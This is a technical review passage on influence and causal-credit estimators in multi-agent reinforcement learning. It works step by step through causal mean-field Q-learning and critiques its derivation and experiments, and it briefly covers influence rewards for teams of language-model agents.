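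*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explain the behaviour of trained agents. The method processes the agents' actions one at a time, in different orders, and measures how each action changes the policies of the teammates who have yet to act. One measure credits an agent for making its teammates more certain of what to do, for example by opening a door on the way to the goal. The method needs only the agents' policies, not their rewards. But greater certainty doesn't always mean that a teammate has benefited, because the action may have left it only one bad option.

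When an effect needs several agents, adding up their individual influences can count it more than once. In a test that Park and colleagues use, two agents must push the same box to a wall, and one agent alone barely moves it. For each part of the state, such as a box's position, their influence score takes how much more that part changes with an agent's real action than with a random one, and adds this up over all agents. If a joint push moves the box by 1 and a random action is a push one time in five, each agent contributes about 0.8, so the score is about 1.6, although the box moved by only 1.

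The reward is higher for parts of the state that the agents rarely manage to change and for those they have influenced in recent steps. Agents trained with this reward solved the task, while agents trained with the ordinary reward or with three other exploration methods did not.

The collective-influence network of Luo and colleagues gives each robot arm two numbers for the combined effect of the other arms, without making such a comparison. In simulation, nine of ten training runs with the network succeeded, while arms trained separately without it did not learn the task adequately in the same number of episodes.

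But the network's only inputs are the height and tilt of the disk, which the arm's policy network already receives, so they add no information about the other arms. The network is trained to raise the critic's value estimate, not to predict what the teammates do. The improvement is real, but it may come from the extra network making the policy easier to train, and the method doesn't estimate a causal effect.

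### Influence between language-model agents

Researchers have also applied influence measures to teams of language models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied two agents that solve maths problems by taking turns. One plans and the other carries out the steps, and the reward depends only on the final answer. Under an earlier training method, ReMA, the agent carrying out the steps often became lazy, leaving its replies blank or copying the planner.

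One agent's causal effect on another can be estimated by blocking the model's attention to the first agent's step and computing the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the next step with and without the block. Measured this way, the second agent's influence fell almost to zero during ReMA training, while the planner's grew. This happened partly because ReMA's training objective divided by the number of turns, which favoured short conversations.

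Correcting the objective didn't fully solve the problem, so Zhang and colleagues added a reward for influence. They remove a step from the conversation and compute

Δ = ln p(next step | conversation without the step) − ln p(next step | full conversation)

They then average Δ over steps that express similar ideas in other attempts, so the result depends less on exact wording. They call this measure Shapley-inspired, although it averages over similar steps, not groups of agents. If a step raises the probability of the next one from 0.2 to 0.6, Δ is about −1.1. A step that makes the next one more likely therefore gets a negative score, so the sign has to change somewhere before the score can reward influence.

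With a 7-billion-parameter model, agents trained this way averaged 58.4% on seven maths benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for ReMA and 55.1% for a single agent. Removing the influence reward lowered the score from 52.3% to 45.3% on a set of olympiad problems. On a smaller set of 40 competition problems, it fell from 62.5% to 52.5%, a difference of four problems.

This measure has the same weakness as the others, because a wrong step can strongly affect the next one. Zhang and colleagues add a separate reward that accounts for correctness. The second agent may discard its earlier replies and start again, and it gets a reward of 1 if hiding those replies makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and −1 in the opposite cases.

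### The estimators side by side

| Method | Replacement for the action | Outcome compared | Steps ahead | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMA | Average over the agent's own policy | Team return | All later steps, through the critic | Credit for the agent's own action |
| Social influence | Average over the influencer's policy | Other agents' policies | Same step or next | Reward for influencing others |
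| Individually inferred communication | Average based on the critic's values | Focal agent's policy | Same step | Choosing whom to ask |
| SCIC | Intervention on the action | Immediate effect on other agents | 1 | Reward for influencing others |
| MAGIC | Random alternatives | Teammates' states | 3 | Reward, reduced when the team does badly |
| Focusing influence | Random action | Parts of the state | 1, with a running total | Reward for joint influence |
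| Policy-based Shapley credit | None; compares before and after the action | Teammates' policies | Within one step | Explaining trained agents |
| Collective influence | None | None | None | Extra input to the policy |
| Language-model influence | Step removed from the conversation | Probability of the next step | 1 | Reward for contributing |

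## Causal mean-field Q-learning, step by step

In causal mean-field Q-learning (CMFQ), the focal agent estimates each neighbour's influence, gives the more influential ones more weight in the mean action, and responds to that mean much as in MF-Q. The influence estimate is used only for this weighting, so no agent earns a reward for affecting others. Ma and colleagues expect the weights to stay reliable as the environment changes because the causal mechanisms behind interactions change less than the environment does.

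### The causal model and its question

In the model, the focal agent's policy has two direct causes, the current state s and the mean action ā:

ā = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n
π = f(s, ā)

Here aₖ is the action that neighbour k took one step earlier, and f is the Boltzmann formula applied to the agent's Q-values. For each neighbour, the agent asks how its policy would change if the mean action were neighbour k's action. In Pearl's notation this is do(ā = aₖ). It deletes the first line, puts aₖ in place of the average, and leaves s and f alone. The effect of neighbour k is the KL divergence between the two policies:

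Eₖ = KL( f(s, ā), f(s, aₖ) )

If Eₖ is zero, the agent would act the same way in both cases. Ma and colleagues read a large effect as a sign of a potential threat, because the action that looks best against the average could be a bad choice against this neighbour. But a KL divergence measures only the size of the difference, so a helpful neighbour can score as high as a dangerous one.

Estimating an effect from records of other people's behaviour is hard, as the crossing example showed. Here the agent can compute both policies directly, because f is its own network. The comparison measures only the mean action's effect as an input to that network. If a neighbour's attack one step ago also lowered the focal agent's health, the comparison misses that effect, because the lower health is part of s in both policies.

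### From effects to a second policy

The agent turns the effects into weights by adding a constant ε to each and dividing by the sum over all neighbours j:

wₖ = (Eₖ + ε) / Σ (Eⱼ + ε)

The agent then forms the weighted mean action ǎ = Σ wₖaₖ and computes a second policy, f(s, ǎ). It acts on this second policy and uses the plain mean only to measure the effects.

The constant ε keeps the weights defined when all neighbours take the same action, because every effect is then zero and each weight would otherwise be 0/0. As ε grows, every weight approaches 1/n, so the method approaches plain averaging. Ma and colleagues include ε to smooth the weights and avoid adding non-stationarity during training.

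### Fight or flee

Suppose the focal agent can fight, with a Q-value of 1, or flee, with a Q-value of 4 times the share of attackers among its neighbours. The exploration rate is 1. If one of its four neighbours attacks, the share is 0.25, so both actions have a Q-value of 1 and the agent flees half the time.

| Mean action replaced by | Share of attackers | Q-value of fleeing | Chance of fleeing | Effect |
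|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain mean) | 0.25 | 1 | 50% | – |
| The attacker's action | 1 | 4 | 95% | 0.855 |
| Another neighbour's action | 0 | 0 | 27% | 0.120 |

With ε near 0, the attacker's weight is 0.855 / (0.855 + 3 × 0.120), or about 0.70, and each of the others gets 0.10. The weighted share of attackers is then 0.70, fleeing has a Q-value of about 2.8, and the agent flees 86% of the time.

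| ε | Attacker's weight | Chance of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.70 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.36 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.26 | 51% |
| Very large | 0.25 | 50% |

Ma and colleagues tried values of ε from 0.001 to 1. How much a given ε smooths the weights depends on the size of the Q-values and on the exploration rate. If both Q-values in the example were ten times smaller, ε = 0.01 would give the attacker a weight of 0.39 instead of 0.69. Raising the exploration rate from 1 to 10 would have the same effect, so a fixed ε smooths the weights more early in training, when agents explore more.

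### The learning loop

CMFQ repeats these steps:

1. Each agent averages its neighbours' last actions and computes its policy for that plain mean.
2. For each neighbour, it puts the neighbour's action in place of the mean, recomputes the policy and takes the KL divergence.
3. It turns the effects into weights, forms the weighted mean action and computes the second policy.
4. All agents draw their actions from their second policies, and the environment returns the rewards and the next state.
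5. The learner stores the state, actions, rewards, next state and weighted mean actions in a replay buffer.
6. After a fixed number of steps, the learner draws samples for each agent and adjusts its network.

The adjustment reduces the squared difference between Q(s, a, ǎ) and the target

y = r + γ max Q⁻(s′, b, ǎ)

where the maximum is over the agent's own actions b, and Q⁻ is a copy of the network that the learner updates only occasionally.

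MF-Q uses the average Q-value under the agent's policy, whereas CMFQ uses the maximum. If the next state were the fight-or-flee example with an attacker's weight of 0.70, the maximum would be about 2.8 and the average about 2.6. Yang and colleagues note that the maximum tends to overestimate values, but suggest this may help an agent find its best response while the others are still changing.

The two published loops also store different mean actions. Each MF-Q sample contains the mean action from the same step as the reward, while the CMFQ pseudocode uses the one from the step before. Implemented as written, the CMFQ network learns the value of an action given the neighbours' previous actions, not their current ones. This matches the information the agent has when it acts, but the method's derivation concerns actions taken at the same step.

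The weights in a stored sample are also the ones computed when it was recorded. Suppose the agent later learns that fleeing is worth only 2 times the share of attackers, not 4. With the same four neighbours taking the same actions, the attacker's weight is now 0.76 instead of 0.70. The network therefore gets different inputs for the same situation from old and new samples. MF-Q doesn't have this problem, because a plain average depends only on what the neighbours did.

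### The derivation with unequal weights

The mean-field derivation started from a joint value that is a plain average of pairwise values. Ma and colleagues replace it with a weighted one:

Q(s, a, a₁, …, aₙ) = Σ wₖ Q(s, a, aₖ)

They then expand each pairwise value around ǎ instead of ā, with deviations δₖ = aₖ − ǎ. The first-order term vanishes as before, because

Σ wₖδₖ = Σ wₖaₖ − ǎ Σ wₖ = ǎ − ǎ = 0

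In the example, the attacker deviates from the weighted share of 0.70 by 0.30 and each of the others by −0.70. The weighted sum is 0.70 × 0.30 − 3 × 0.10 × 0.70 = 0. What remains is

Q(s, a, a₁, …, aₙ) = Q(s, a, ǎ) + ½ Σ wₖ δₖ · Hₖ δₖ

CMFQ drops the last sum, which lies between −L and L if L is the fastest rate at which the slope of Q can change. With weights, the tighter bound from the unweighted case becomes (L/2)(1 − Σ ǎ_b²), which is 0.19L for the plain mean in the example and 0.21L for the weighted mean. Moving weight to an unusual neighbour can therefore make the approximation slightly worse.

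The algebra works for any weights that add up to 1, including random ones, so it gives no reason to prefer causal effects. Ma and colleagues assume that a pairwise value should count in proportion to the neighbour's potential influence on the policy. This is questionable for neighbours like the one with the horn, who lowers the driver's return without affecting any choice. When ε is near 0, that neighbour's weight is close to zero, so the weighted formula leaves out a real loss.

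### Neighbours with the same action get the same weight

The effect Eₖ depends on the state, the plain mean action and neighbour k's action. The state and the mean action are the same for all neighbours of a focal agent, so two neighbours that take the same action always get the same weight, wherever they stand. If E(b) is the effect of a neighbour that takes action b, and ā_b is the share of neighbours taking it, the weighted share is

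ǎ_b = ā_b (E(b) + ε) / Σ ā_c (E(c) + ε)

where the sum runs over all actions c. The right-hand side contains nothing except ε, the state and the plain mean action. The weighted mean action is therefore a function of what MF-Q already has as input, and it adds no information about who did what.

In the example where one of ten cars is braking, CMFQ gives the braking car the same weight whether it is directly ahead or three lanes away. The weighted share of braking is the same in both cases, so CMFQ, like MF-Q, can't tell them apart, although attention can.

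The battle game has 21 actions, as Li and colleagues note, so a focal agent can give at most 21 different weights at one step. The Farama Foundation, which publishes a version of the game, lists the actions as doing nothing, 12 moves and 8 attacks on nearby squares. Two enemies on opposite sides of the focal agent attack it with different actions, so their weights can differ. But an enemy attacking the focal agent from the right gets the same weight as a distant enemy attacking a square to its own left.

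Ma and colleagues plot the weights that one agent in this game gives its teammates, and explain them by position. For example, they say agents on the front line have high weights because they are fighting, and agents at the far edge because they can flank the enemy. Under the formula, position can affect the weights only through the actions that agents in that position tend to take.

A large enough MF-Q network could therefore learn any policy that a trained CMFQ agent follows. If CMFQ performs better, it must be because the reweighted input improves learning or generalization to new situations.

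### Unusual actions gain weight

An action that most neighbours take is already close to the average, so putting it in place of the average usually changes little. A rare action is further from the average and tends to have a larger effect. With one attacker among four neighbours, this makes the agent more cautious. With three attackers, it does the opposite:

| Attackers among four neighbours | Chance of fleeing, plain mean | Chance of fleeing, ε near 0 | Chance of fleeing, ε = 1 |
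|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 1 | 50% | 86% | 60% |
| 2 | 73% | 62% | 70% |
| 3 | 88% | 38% | 82% |
| 4 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

When three neighbours attack, each attacker has an effect of only 0.04, while the one neighbour that holds back has an effect of 0.83 and gets 87% of the weight. The agent then acts as if almost nobody were attacking. With ε = 1 the order is sensible again, though with two or three attackers the agent flees slightly less often than it does with the plain mean.

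The Q-values in this table are fixed, whereas a real network trains on the weighted shares. It would receive a share of about 0.13 whenever three neighbours attack, and could learn that fleeing is the better action there. But the effects come from the same network, so the weights would change too. The formula does not ensure that more attackers produce a higher weighted share.

### What the intervention compares

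Replacing the whole average with neighbour k's action shows what the focal agent would do if every neighbour copied k. The estimators in the previous section mostly measure the effect of changing one agent's action while the others stay the same. In the example, if the attacker had not attacked, the share would be 0 and the chance of fleeing 27%. If one of the others had attacked too, the share would be 0.5 and the chance 73%. Both changes have an effect of 0.120, so all four neighbours matter equally by that measure.

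Leaving a neighbour out of the average gives a third set of weights. Removing the attacker lowers the share to 0, an effect of 0.120, and removing one of the others raises it to 1/3, an effect of 0.014. The attacker's weight would be 0.74, close to CMFQ's 0.70. All three calculations are interventions on the same causal model, so the model alone doesn't determine the weights. Ma and colleagues say the choice of intervention is the main question they leave open.

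The copying question may also give the network inputs unlike any it has trained on. An input in which everyone attacks occurs only if all neighbours attack at once. If 20 neighbours each attack independently with probability 0.25, that happens about once in a trillion steps. For such an input, the network has to extrapolate from more mixed ones. It does not train on the plain mean either, since the replay buffer stores only weighted means.

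#### Does a trained network know about causes?

Ma and colleagues themselves raise a more general doubt about whether every neural network can support causal conclusions. The argument uses Pearl's three-level hierarchy of questions, which covers associations, interventions and counterfactuals. According to *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023), the information that answers questions at one level is generally not enough to answer those at the next. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) applies this to neural networks. Many networks can fit the same observations equally well and still predict different effects for the same intervention.

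A policy network learns by acting in its environment, which places it at the level of interventions for the agent's own actions, since it varies these through exploration. This doesn't extend to the neighbours' actions, which the neighbours choose themselves, often in response to things the focal agent can't see.

In the example of the driver behind a truck, CMFQ would give the visible car a large weight because it affects the driver's policy, even though its braking is only a sign of the hidden light and has no effect on the danger. Early in training, all agents act almost at random, so the neighbours' actions are less tied to hidden causes and the Q-values are closer to real effects.

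The CMFQ paper also calls the policy under do(ā = aₖ) "counterfactual", a word that usually refers to the third level of Pearl's causal hierarchy. To answer a counterfactual question, we use what happened to infer the background factors, then change one thing while keeping those factors fixed. In CMFQ the state and the mean action determine the policy completely, so there are no background factors to infer, and interventional and counterfactual questions have the same answer.

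### What the agent must observe and compute

The focal agent needs its own observation and its neighbours' last actions, but not their rewards, their policies, or their observations, which Attention-MFQ requires. Because neighbours with the same action get the same weight, the agent only needs to know how many took each action, as in MF-Q.

The requirement is harder to meet if agents act at different times. Yang, whose work on idle agents came up earlier, warns against filling the gaps with old actions. In CMFQ, an outdated action can distort the agent's choices more than it would in a plain average. Suppose nobody is attacking any more, but the record for one of the four neighbours still shows its last attack. With correct information, the agent would flee 27% of the time. The outdated record raises this to 50% with the plain mean and to 86% with CMFQ and ε near 0.

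CMFQ also needs more computation per decision. If one pass through the Q-network returns the values of all the agent's actions, MF-Q needs one pass per decision. CMFQ needs one for the plain mean, one for each neighbour and one for the weighted mean, so an agent with 50 neighbours needs 52. Computing the effect once per distinct action avoids most of these passes, and in the battle game it limits the total to 23 however many neighbours there are. Updating the network takes about as much computation as in MF-Q, because the replay buffer already stores the weighted mean actions, which are the same size as plain ones.

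## What the tests of causal weighting show

Since CMFQ's weighted average adds no information to what MF-Q already has, any advantage must come from how well the agents learn and play. Ma and colleagues tested for such an advantage in three simulated games: a battle, a hunt on a grid, and a hunt in open space with obstacles.

### The battle game

Yang and colleagues tested MF-Q on the same battle game, but with different rewards. Here a soldier earns 5 for a kill and loses 0.1 for each attack, 0.005 for each move and 0.1 for dying. In the original test, a hit also earned 0.2. Without that bonus, only the soldier who makes the kill gains anything, and its helpers lose reward for their attacks.

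In the version of the game that *SCoUT* (2026) uses, a soldier has 10 health points, loses 2 per hit and regains 0.1 per step, so a lone attacker needs six hits to kill one, while five attackers can do it in one step. Under the rewards of Ma and colleagues, the five earn 4.5 in total, slightly more than the lone attacker's 4.4, but one of them gets 4.9 and the other four lose 0.1 each.

Each method learned by playing against itself with 64 soldiers per side, and the trained armies then fought one another. MF-Q beat independent Q-learning, Attention-MFQ beat MF-Q, and CMFQ beat all three. In recordings of the battles, CMFQ soldiers surround enemies and come to help when a teammate attacks, while MF-Q soldiers meet the enemy head-on.

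Ma and colleagues then put the same armies into larger battles, each time against an MF-Q army trained at the size of that battle. CMFQ won nearly 100% of battles at 100 against 100, and 32% at 400 against 400. The MF-Q and Attention-MFQ armies trained at 64 did worse than CMFQ.

Ma and colleagues conclude that users will no longer have to retrain when the number of agents multiplies. The result at 400 doesn't support this, since the MF-Q army trained at that size did better than CMFQ. The result at 100 is more impressive, but CMFQ had already beaten MF-Q at 64, so it may just be stronger at both sizes. A CMFQ army trained at 400 would show how much CMFQ loses by training in smaller battles, but the published tests don't include one.

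A bigger army also doesn't necessarily give each soldier more neighbours. In *SCoUT* the map grows with the army, from 40 × 40 squares for 64 soldiers per side to 50 × 50 for 100. Soldiers start two squares apart and see others within a radius of 3 squares, so a soldier inside the formation starts with 8 teammates in view, whether the army has 64 soldiers or 400. On a 40 × 40 map, two armies of 400 would fill half the squares. Ma and colleagues don't state their map sizes, so it's unclear how crowded their larger battles were. Crowding matters because the theoretical condition for learning to settle depends on the number of neighbours and the influence bound, not the total number of agents.

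They also don't report how many times they trained each method, or how many battles each win rate is based on. If the 32% came from 50 battles, the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 45%. Differences between training runs would add to this uncertainty. In Yu and colleagues' StarCraft tests, the standard deviation of a method's win rate over five training runs ranged from 1.5 to 5.8 percentage points.

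### Random weights and smoother weights

Ma and colleagues tested whether any disturbance of the average would help, for instance by making agents explore more. They replaced the causal effects with random numbers and kept the rest of the method. This version did worse than plain MF-Q, so random reweighting alone doesn't explain CMFQ's results.

But random weights are easy to beat. Suppose one of four neighbours attacks, and the random effects lie between 0 and 1. The weighted share of attackers then varies around 0.25 with a standard deviation of about 0.12, even if no neighbour changes its action. The agent gets a noisier version of MF-Q's input, so we expect it to play worse.

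A stricter control would compare CMFQ with a simple rule that needs no causal calculation. One candidate is to weight each action by its rarity, since CMFQ tends to give rare actions more weight. If that rule did as well as CMFQ, the KL divergences would add nothing.

The other ablation varied ε, the constant that smooths the weights, from 0.001 to 1. Training converged for every value, and CMFQ still beat the other methods, but at larger values its win rate came close to MF-Q's. This suggests that the weighting itself improves play. It is better evidence than the random weights provide, because a larger ε makes the weights more equal without changing the neighbours' ranking.

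The two findings are consistent only if the gaps between methods were small, because Attention-MFQ beat MF-Q, so an army that plays about as well as MF-Q should lose to Attention-MFQ. Ma and colleagues also don't state which ε they used in the main tests.

### Predators and prey

In the cooperative game, predators have to surround prey that move 1.5 times as fast as they do. Predators are four times as large as prey, so they can block the prey's way. A predator gets a reward of 1 for surrounding a prey, and the prey gets −1. Predators can also attack, but an attack does no damage and lowers the predator's reward by 0.2.

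Ma and colleagues trained all methods with 20 predators and 40 prey. They then let one method control the predators and another the prey, with the original numbers, 4 times as many (80 and 160) and 9 times as many (180 and 360). CMFQ's predators earned the highest total reward, and their total changed the least as the groups grew. Attention-MFQ came second, and its reward changed with group size in much the same way as MF-Q's.

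Ma and colleagues read a flat line as a sign of good scaling. That is correct if the line shows reward per predator. But the name "total reward" suggests a sum over all predators, in which case the average predator earns a ninth as much in a group of 180 as in a group of 20.

The recordings show a clearer difference in tactics. CMFQ's predators learned to drive prey to the edge of the map, and in the largest game they also used teammates as walls once those teammates had caught prey. Attention-MFQ's predators were more spread out, and more of them were idle.

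### The particle environment

The last test used a particle environment, where agents move freely on a plane. It had 20 predators, 40 prey and 20 obstacles, and the prey were 1.3 times as fast as the predators. A predator that collided with a prey earned 10, and the prey lost 10. Prey could escape by running away forever, so Ma and colleagues marked out an area and penalised any prey outside it, by an amount that rose with distance up to 10. They didn't test larger groups in this environment, because an agent's input there grows with the number of agents.

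The table gives the average reward per agent and step over ten test runs. The last two columns, which are not in the paper, split the prey's loss by assuming that each collision adds 10 to one predator's reward and subtracts 10 from one prey's. There are twice as many prey as predators, so the average prey then loses half as much as the average predator gains.

| Predators | Prey | Predator reward | Prey reward | Prey's loss from collisions | Rest of prey's loss |
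|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MF-Q | CMFQ | 4.23 | −8.64 | 2.1 | 6.5 |
| CMFQ | MF-Q | 6.68 | −13.05 | 3.3 | 9.7 |
| MF-Q | Attention-MFQ | 4.01 | −8.47 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| Attention-MFQ | MF-Q | 6.05 | −12.46 | 3.0 | 9.4 |
| CMFQ | Attention-MFQ | 3.15 | −11.07 | 1.6 | 9.5 |
| Attention-MFQ | CMFQ | 3.02 | −4.23 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Against MF-Q's prey, CMFQ's predators earned about 10% more than Attention-MFQ's. But against MF-Q's predators, Attention-MFQ's prey lost slightly less than CMFQ's (8.47 versus 8.64), and MF-Q's predators earned slightly less from them. When the two methods were tested against each other, CMFQ's predators earned 3.15 and Attention-MFQ's earned 3.02. Ma and colleagues give no measure of spread, so these small gaps could be due to chance.

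The only large gap between CMFQ and Attention-MFQ is in the prey rewards of the last two rows, −11.07 and −4.23. The predators received nearly the same reward in both matches, so collisions can explain almost none of this gap, and most of it must come from penalties for leaving the area. By the same calculation, MF-Q's prey received penalties close to the maximum of 10, so they must have spent nearly all their time far outside. The prey column therefore mainly measures how well each method learned to stay inside the boundary. The calculation overstates the penalties if a predator often touches several prey at once and is rewarded for only one.

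The table also has no match between MF-Q predators and MF-Q prey, which would show how much of the 6.68 and the 6.05 is due to weak prey.

### Replication and later work

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of these results. Later mean-field methods also try to improve on the plain average, but with other kinds of weights. *Bi-level Mean Field* sorts agents into groups that can change during training, and gives each agent the plain average of its own group plus a weighted summary of the other groups. *Embedded Mean Field Reinforcement Learning for Perimeter-defense Game* applies attention only to a fixed share of the agents, those with the highest scores.

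### Do the weights measure a neighbour's influence?

Ma and colleagues give two reasons for the causal reading. First, the agent can compute its policy exactly, both before and after an intervention. Second, they argue that a network that learned by interacting with its environment contains enough causal knowledge for the estimate. The second reason is weak for the neighbours' actions, as explained above.

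The exact calculation is causal in a narrow sense. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) treats an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output, but keeps each input separate from the real-world feature it records. Changing an input shows how the algorithm works, but not what causes what outside the computer.

Within that limit, intervening is better than relying on correlation. In one of their examples, a function returns its first input and ignores its second, but the two inputs always have the same value, 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. A method based on observed correlations attributes half of that difference, 0.25, to the second input, while a method based on interventions correctly attributes none of it.

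CMFQ's intervention changes the mean action that the network reads but leaves the neighbours' actual actions unchanged. The result therefore measures how sensitive the focal agent's current policy is to neighbour k's action, not how neighbour k affects the agent's health, position or return.

Sensitivity could still be a good stand-in for influence once an agent has learned the game, since it should then react to the neighbours that matter. But at the start of training the Q-values are arbitrary, so the weights are too. Even a well-trained agent may react to neighbours that have no effect on it.

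Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, worked out when a change in a model's output also indicates a cause in the world. A model that has learned to predict drownings from ice cream sales will predict more drownings if we raise the sales figure, although ice cream drowns nobody. They prove that an input with a non-zero average effect on the model's output is a direct cause of the real outcome if four conditions hold:

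- The statistical dependencies in the data match the causal structure behind them.
- The model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly.
- No input is itself an effect of the outcome.
- No relevant variable is missing from the data.

CMFQ's agents see only part of the state, and their networks are approximations that keep changing, so at least two of the conditions fail. This can cause errors, as in the example of the driver behind the truck. The visible car is what Cheng and colleagues call a proxy, meaning an observed effect of a hidden cause, in this case the traffic light. They prove that proxies also get non-zero effects. They accept a proxy as a substitute for its hidden cause, which is reasonable for explaining a prediction but not for ranking neighbours by influence.

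A weight can also be too small. *Null importance* (2026) defines the causal relevance of a variable as the largest difference in outcome between any two settings of it. CMFQ compares only the neighbour's current action with the average action. It therefore calculates an effect of zero for a car directly ahead that drives at the same steady speed as every other car, even though that car could cause a crash by braking.

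#### Hidden common causes

The hidden traffic light is an example of a general problem in games. *Deconfounded Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes this problem in teams that share a reward, where the environment affects both the state and the team's value, which biases the credit each agent gets.

*Learning in Causal Markov Games* (Maiti and Bareinboim, 2026) gives a general model, the causal Markov game. This is a Markov game in which hidden factors influence both what the agents are inclined to do and the rewards and next states. The reward observed after an action can therefore differ from the reward that would follow if someone set that action from outside.

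The example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Hidden circumstances, such as the strength of the evidence, affect both the suspects' inclinations and the outcome. In one version, the suspects' inclinations always suit the circumstances, while in the other they always favour the wrong choice.

If both suspects ignore their inclinations, the two versions are identical, and in the standard equilibrium both betray and get −1.9 each. If they follow their inclinations, they get 0 each in the first version and −2.4 each in the second. In the second version, they can still get 0 by doing the opposite of their inclinations. Maiti and Bareinboim prove that every Markov game in which some agent has at least two actions has such a pair of versions, and that the gap between the payoffs can be arbitrarily large.

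For the driver behind the truck, suppose the hidden light is red half the time. The visible car brakes with probability 0.9 on red and 0.1 on green. Driving on earns −2 on red and 1 on green. The table shows what driving on is worth on average:

| Source of the car's action | Car brakes | Car doesn't brake |
|---|---|---|
| The car's own habit, as in the records | −1.7 | 0.7 |
| A random choice by an experimenter | −0.5 | −0.5 |

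CMFQ learns from records like those in the top row. Reacting to the car makes sense as long as the car keeps its habit, because −1.7 is then the correct value. Weights based on signs may therefore improve play, even though they don't measure what the neighbour causes.

The remedies don't scale easily. Maiti and Bareinboim's main algorithm requires observing every agent's inclination after each step, and the number of episodes it needs grows with the cube of the number of joint actions. For larger problems, they also propose an addition to neural-network learners. In a particle environment with a hidden wind, agents with this addition did better than those without it.

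#### An experiment on influence

An experimenter who can restart the battle game from a saved position could measure a neighbour's true influence directly. They would replace that neighbour's action, hold all other actions fixed for that step, play on, and record how much the focal agent's reward changes over the next few steps. Doing this for every neighbour would give a ranking, and the separation score of Yu and colleagues, where 0.5 means chance, could show how well CMFQ's weights agree with it.

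The StarCraft results suggest that this score is informative. On one map, quadrupling the training of the predictive model behind the influence estimate raised the score from 0.57 to 0.91 and the win rate from 86.8% to 95.6%. With strong noise added to the model, the score fell to 0.55 and the win rate to 82.4%.

CMFQ gives equal weights to neighbours that take the same action, so its score among them has to be 0.5. How well the weights separate neighbours that take different actions is an open question. The weights would count as a measure of influence if they scored well above 0.5 on those neighbours, and above a simple rule such as giving every attack double weight.

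The experiment also needs a check for hidden causes. Neighbours could act at random in 10% of training steps, so that nothing hidden can affect their actions in those steps. A Q-network trained only on those steps would learn the effects of the neighbours' actions without the hidden causes. If its weights differ greatly from CMFQ's, then CMFQ's weights partly reflect a correlation between the neighbours' actions and hidden causes.

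### Do the weights steady learning?

Ma and colleagues also claim that CMFQ reduces non-stationarity by concentrating on the crucial interactions, whose causal mechanisms they take to be relatively invariant.

The game's transition and reward functions are invariant, but CMFQ intervenes instead on the focal agent's own policy, which changes with every update of the agent's Q-network. The diagram, with its arrows from the state and the mean action to the policy, stays fixed, but the weights depend on numbers that it doesn't contain.

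The weights can therefore change even when the Q-values and the neighbours' behaviour stay the same. In the fight-or-flee example with ε = 0.01, the attacker's weight rises as the exploration rate falls. This raises the share of attackers in the input to CMFQ's network, while the share in MF-Q's input stays at 0.25.

*Embedded Mean Field Reinforcement Learning for Perimeter-defense Game* keeps its weights from drifting by freezing the attention network while the Q-network learns, so the same situation always produces the same weights. CMFQ can't do this because its weights come from the Q-network itself.

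Unequal weights also make an agent react more strongly to a single neighbour. In the same example, with the Q-values fixed, one neighbour switching between attacking and not attacking changes the value of fleeing by 1 under the plain average. Under CMFQ, the same switch can change the value by up to 3.5 with ε near 0, and by up to 1.5 with ε = 1. The influence bound would then require more exploration to guarantee that learning settles.

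Concentrating weight on a few neighbours could still reduce drift if they were the right ones. Suppose only the car directly ahead matters to a driver, and nine other cars go from braking 10% of the time to 50%. The unweighted average braking rate across all ten cars rises by 0.36. If the car ahead had a weight of 0.86, as in the attention example, the weighted average would rise by only about 0.06. But CMFQ gives a braking car the same weight wherever it is, so it can't reduce drift in this way.

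#### What the experiments measured

The experiments measured rewards and win rates, not drift. Every method's total reward settled at a stable value during training, including those of MF-Q and independent Q-learning, so the curves don't show that CMFQ made learning steadier. A stable total reward also doesn't show that the policies have settled. In matching pennies, for example, the players' rewards always add up to zero, even while their strategies keep cycling.

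The tests with larger groups can't fill the gap, because no agent was learning during them.

*Dealing with Non-Stationarity in MARL via Trust-Region Decomposition* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) defines the drift an agent faces as the largest KL divergence between the other agents' old and new joint policies. If this drift is at most δ, the transition and reward rules the agent faces shift by at most a constant times √δ.

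The exact value is hard to compute, so Li and colleagues approximate it. Each agent learns to predict the others' actions from past observations, and they estimate the drift from the gaps between these predictions and the others' actual policies. They weight each gap by how much the other agent's action matters to the focal agent's critic, which is another use of influence. In their tests, this measure fell gradually as their own method trained. The fall is weak evidence for the method unless it is faster than under a comparable method, because the policies of any converging learner change less over time.

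*LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* uses two other measures that a learner can compute during training, one for how much the rewards fluctuate and one for how far the policies diverge. To reduce computation, it changes the policies of one group of agents at a time and looks at the effect on all the other agents.

Lin and colleagues' point about frozen agents suggests an even simpler measurement. An experimenter could freeze the focal agent's policy, let the others continue to learn, and record how the focal agent's average return changes. Any systematic change must come from the others.

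#### An experiment on drift

These measurements would show how much the environment changes, but not whether CMFQ copes better with the changes. *Tracking Drift* (2026) offers a way to measure how well a single learner copes. It compares each run in a changing environment with a matching run in a steady one and adds up the performance lost to the change. It also measures how long the learner takes to recover after a sudden change.

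For CMFQ, the changing run would be normal training, in which all agents learn together. For the steady run, an experimenter could save the neighbours' policies at many points during that training, then draw each episode's neighbours at random from the saved policies. The focal agent would meet the same range of neighbours, from unskilled to skilled, but in random order, so its environment wouldn't drift. This would also avoid the weakness of the router experiment, where the steady run had better neighbours than the changing one.

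The table shows two invented sets of win rates that such an experiment could produce:

| Possible result | MF-Q, steady | MF-Q, changing | CMFQ, steady | CMFQ, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMFQ copes better with drift | 60% | 40% | 60% | 55% |
| CMFQ plays better in general | 60% | 40% | 75% | 55% |

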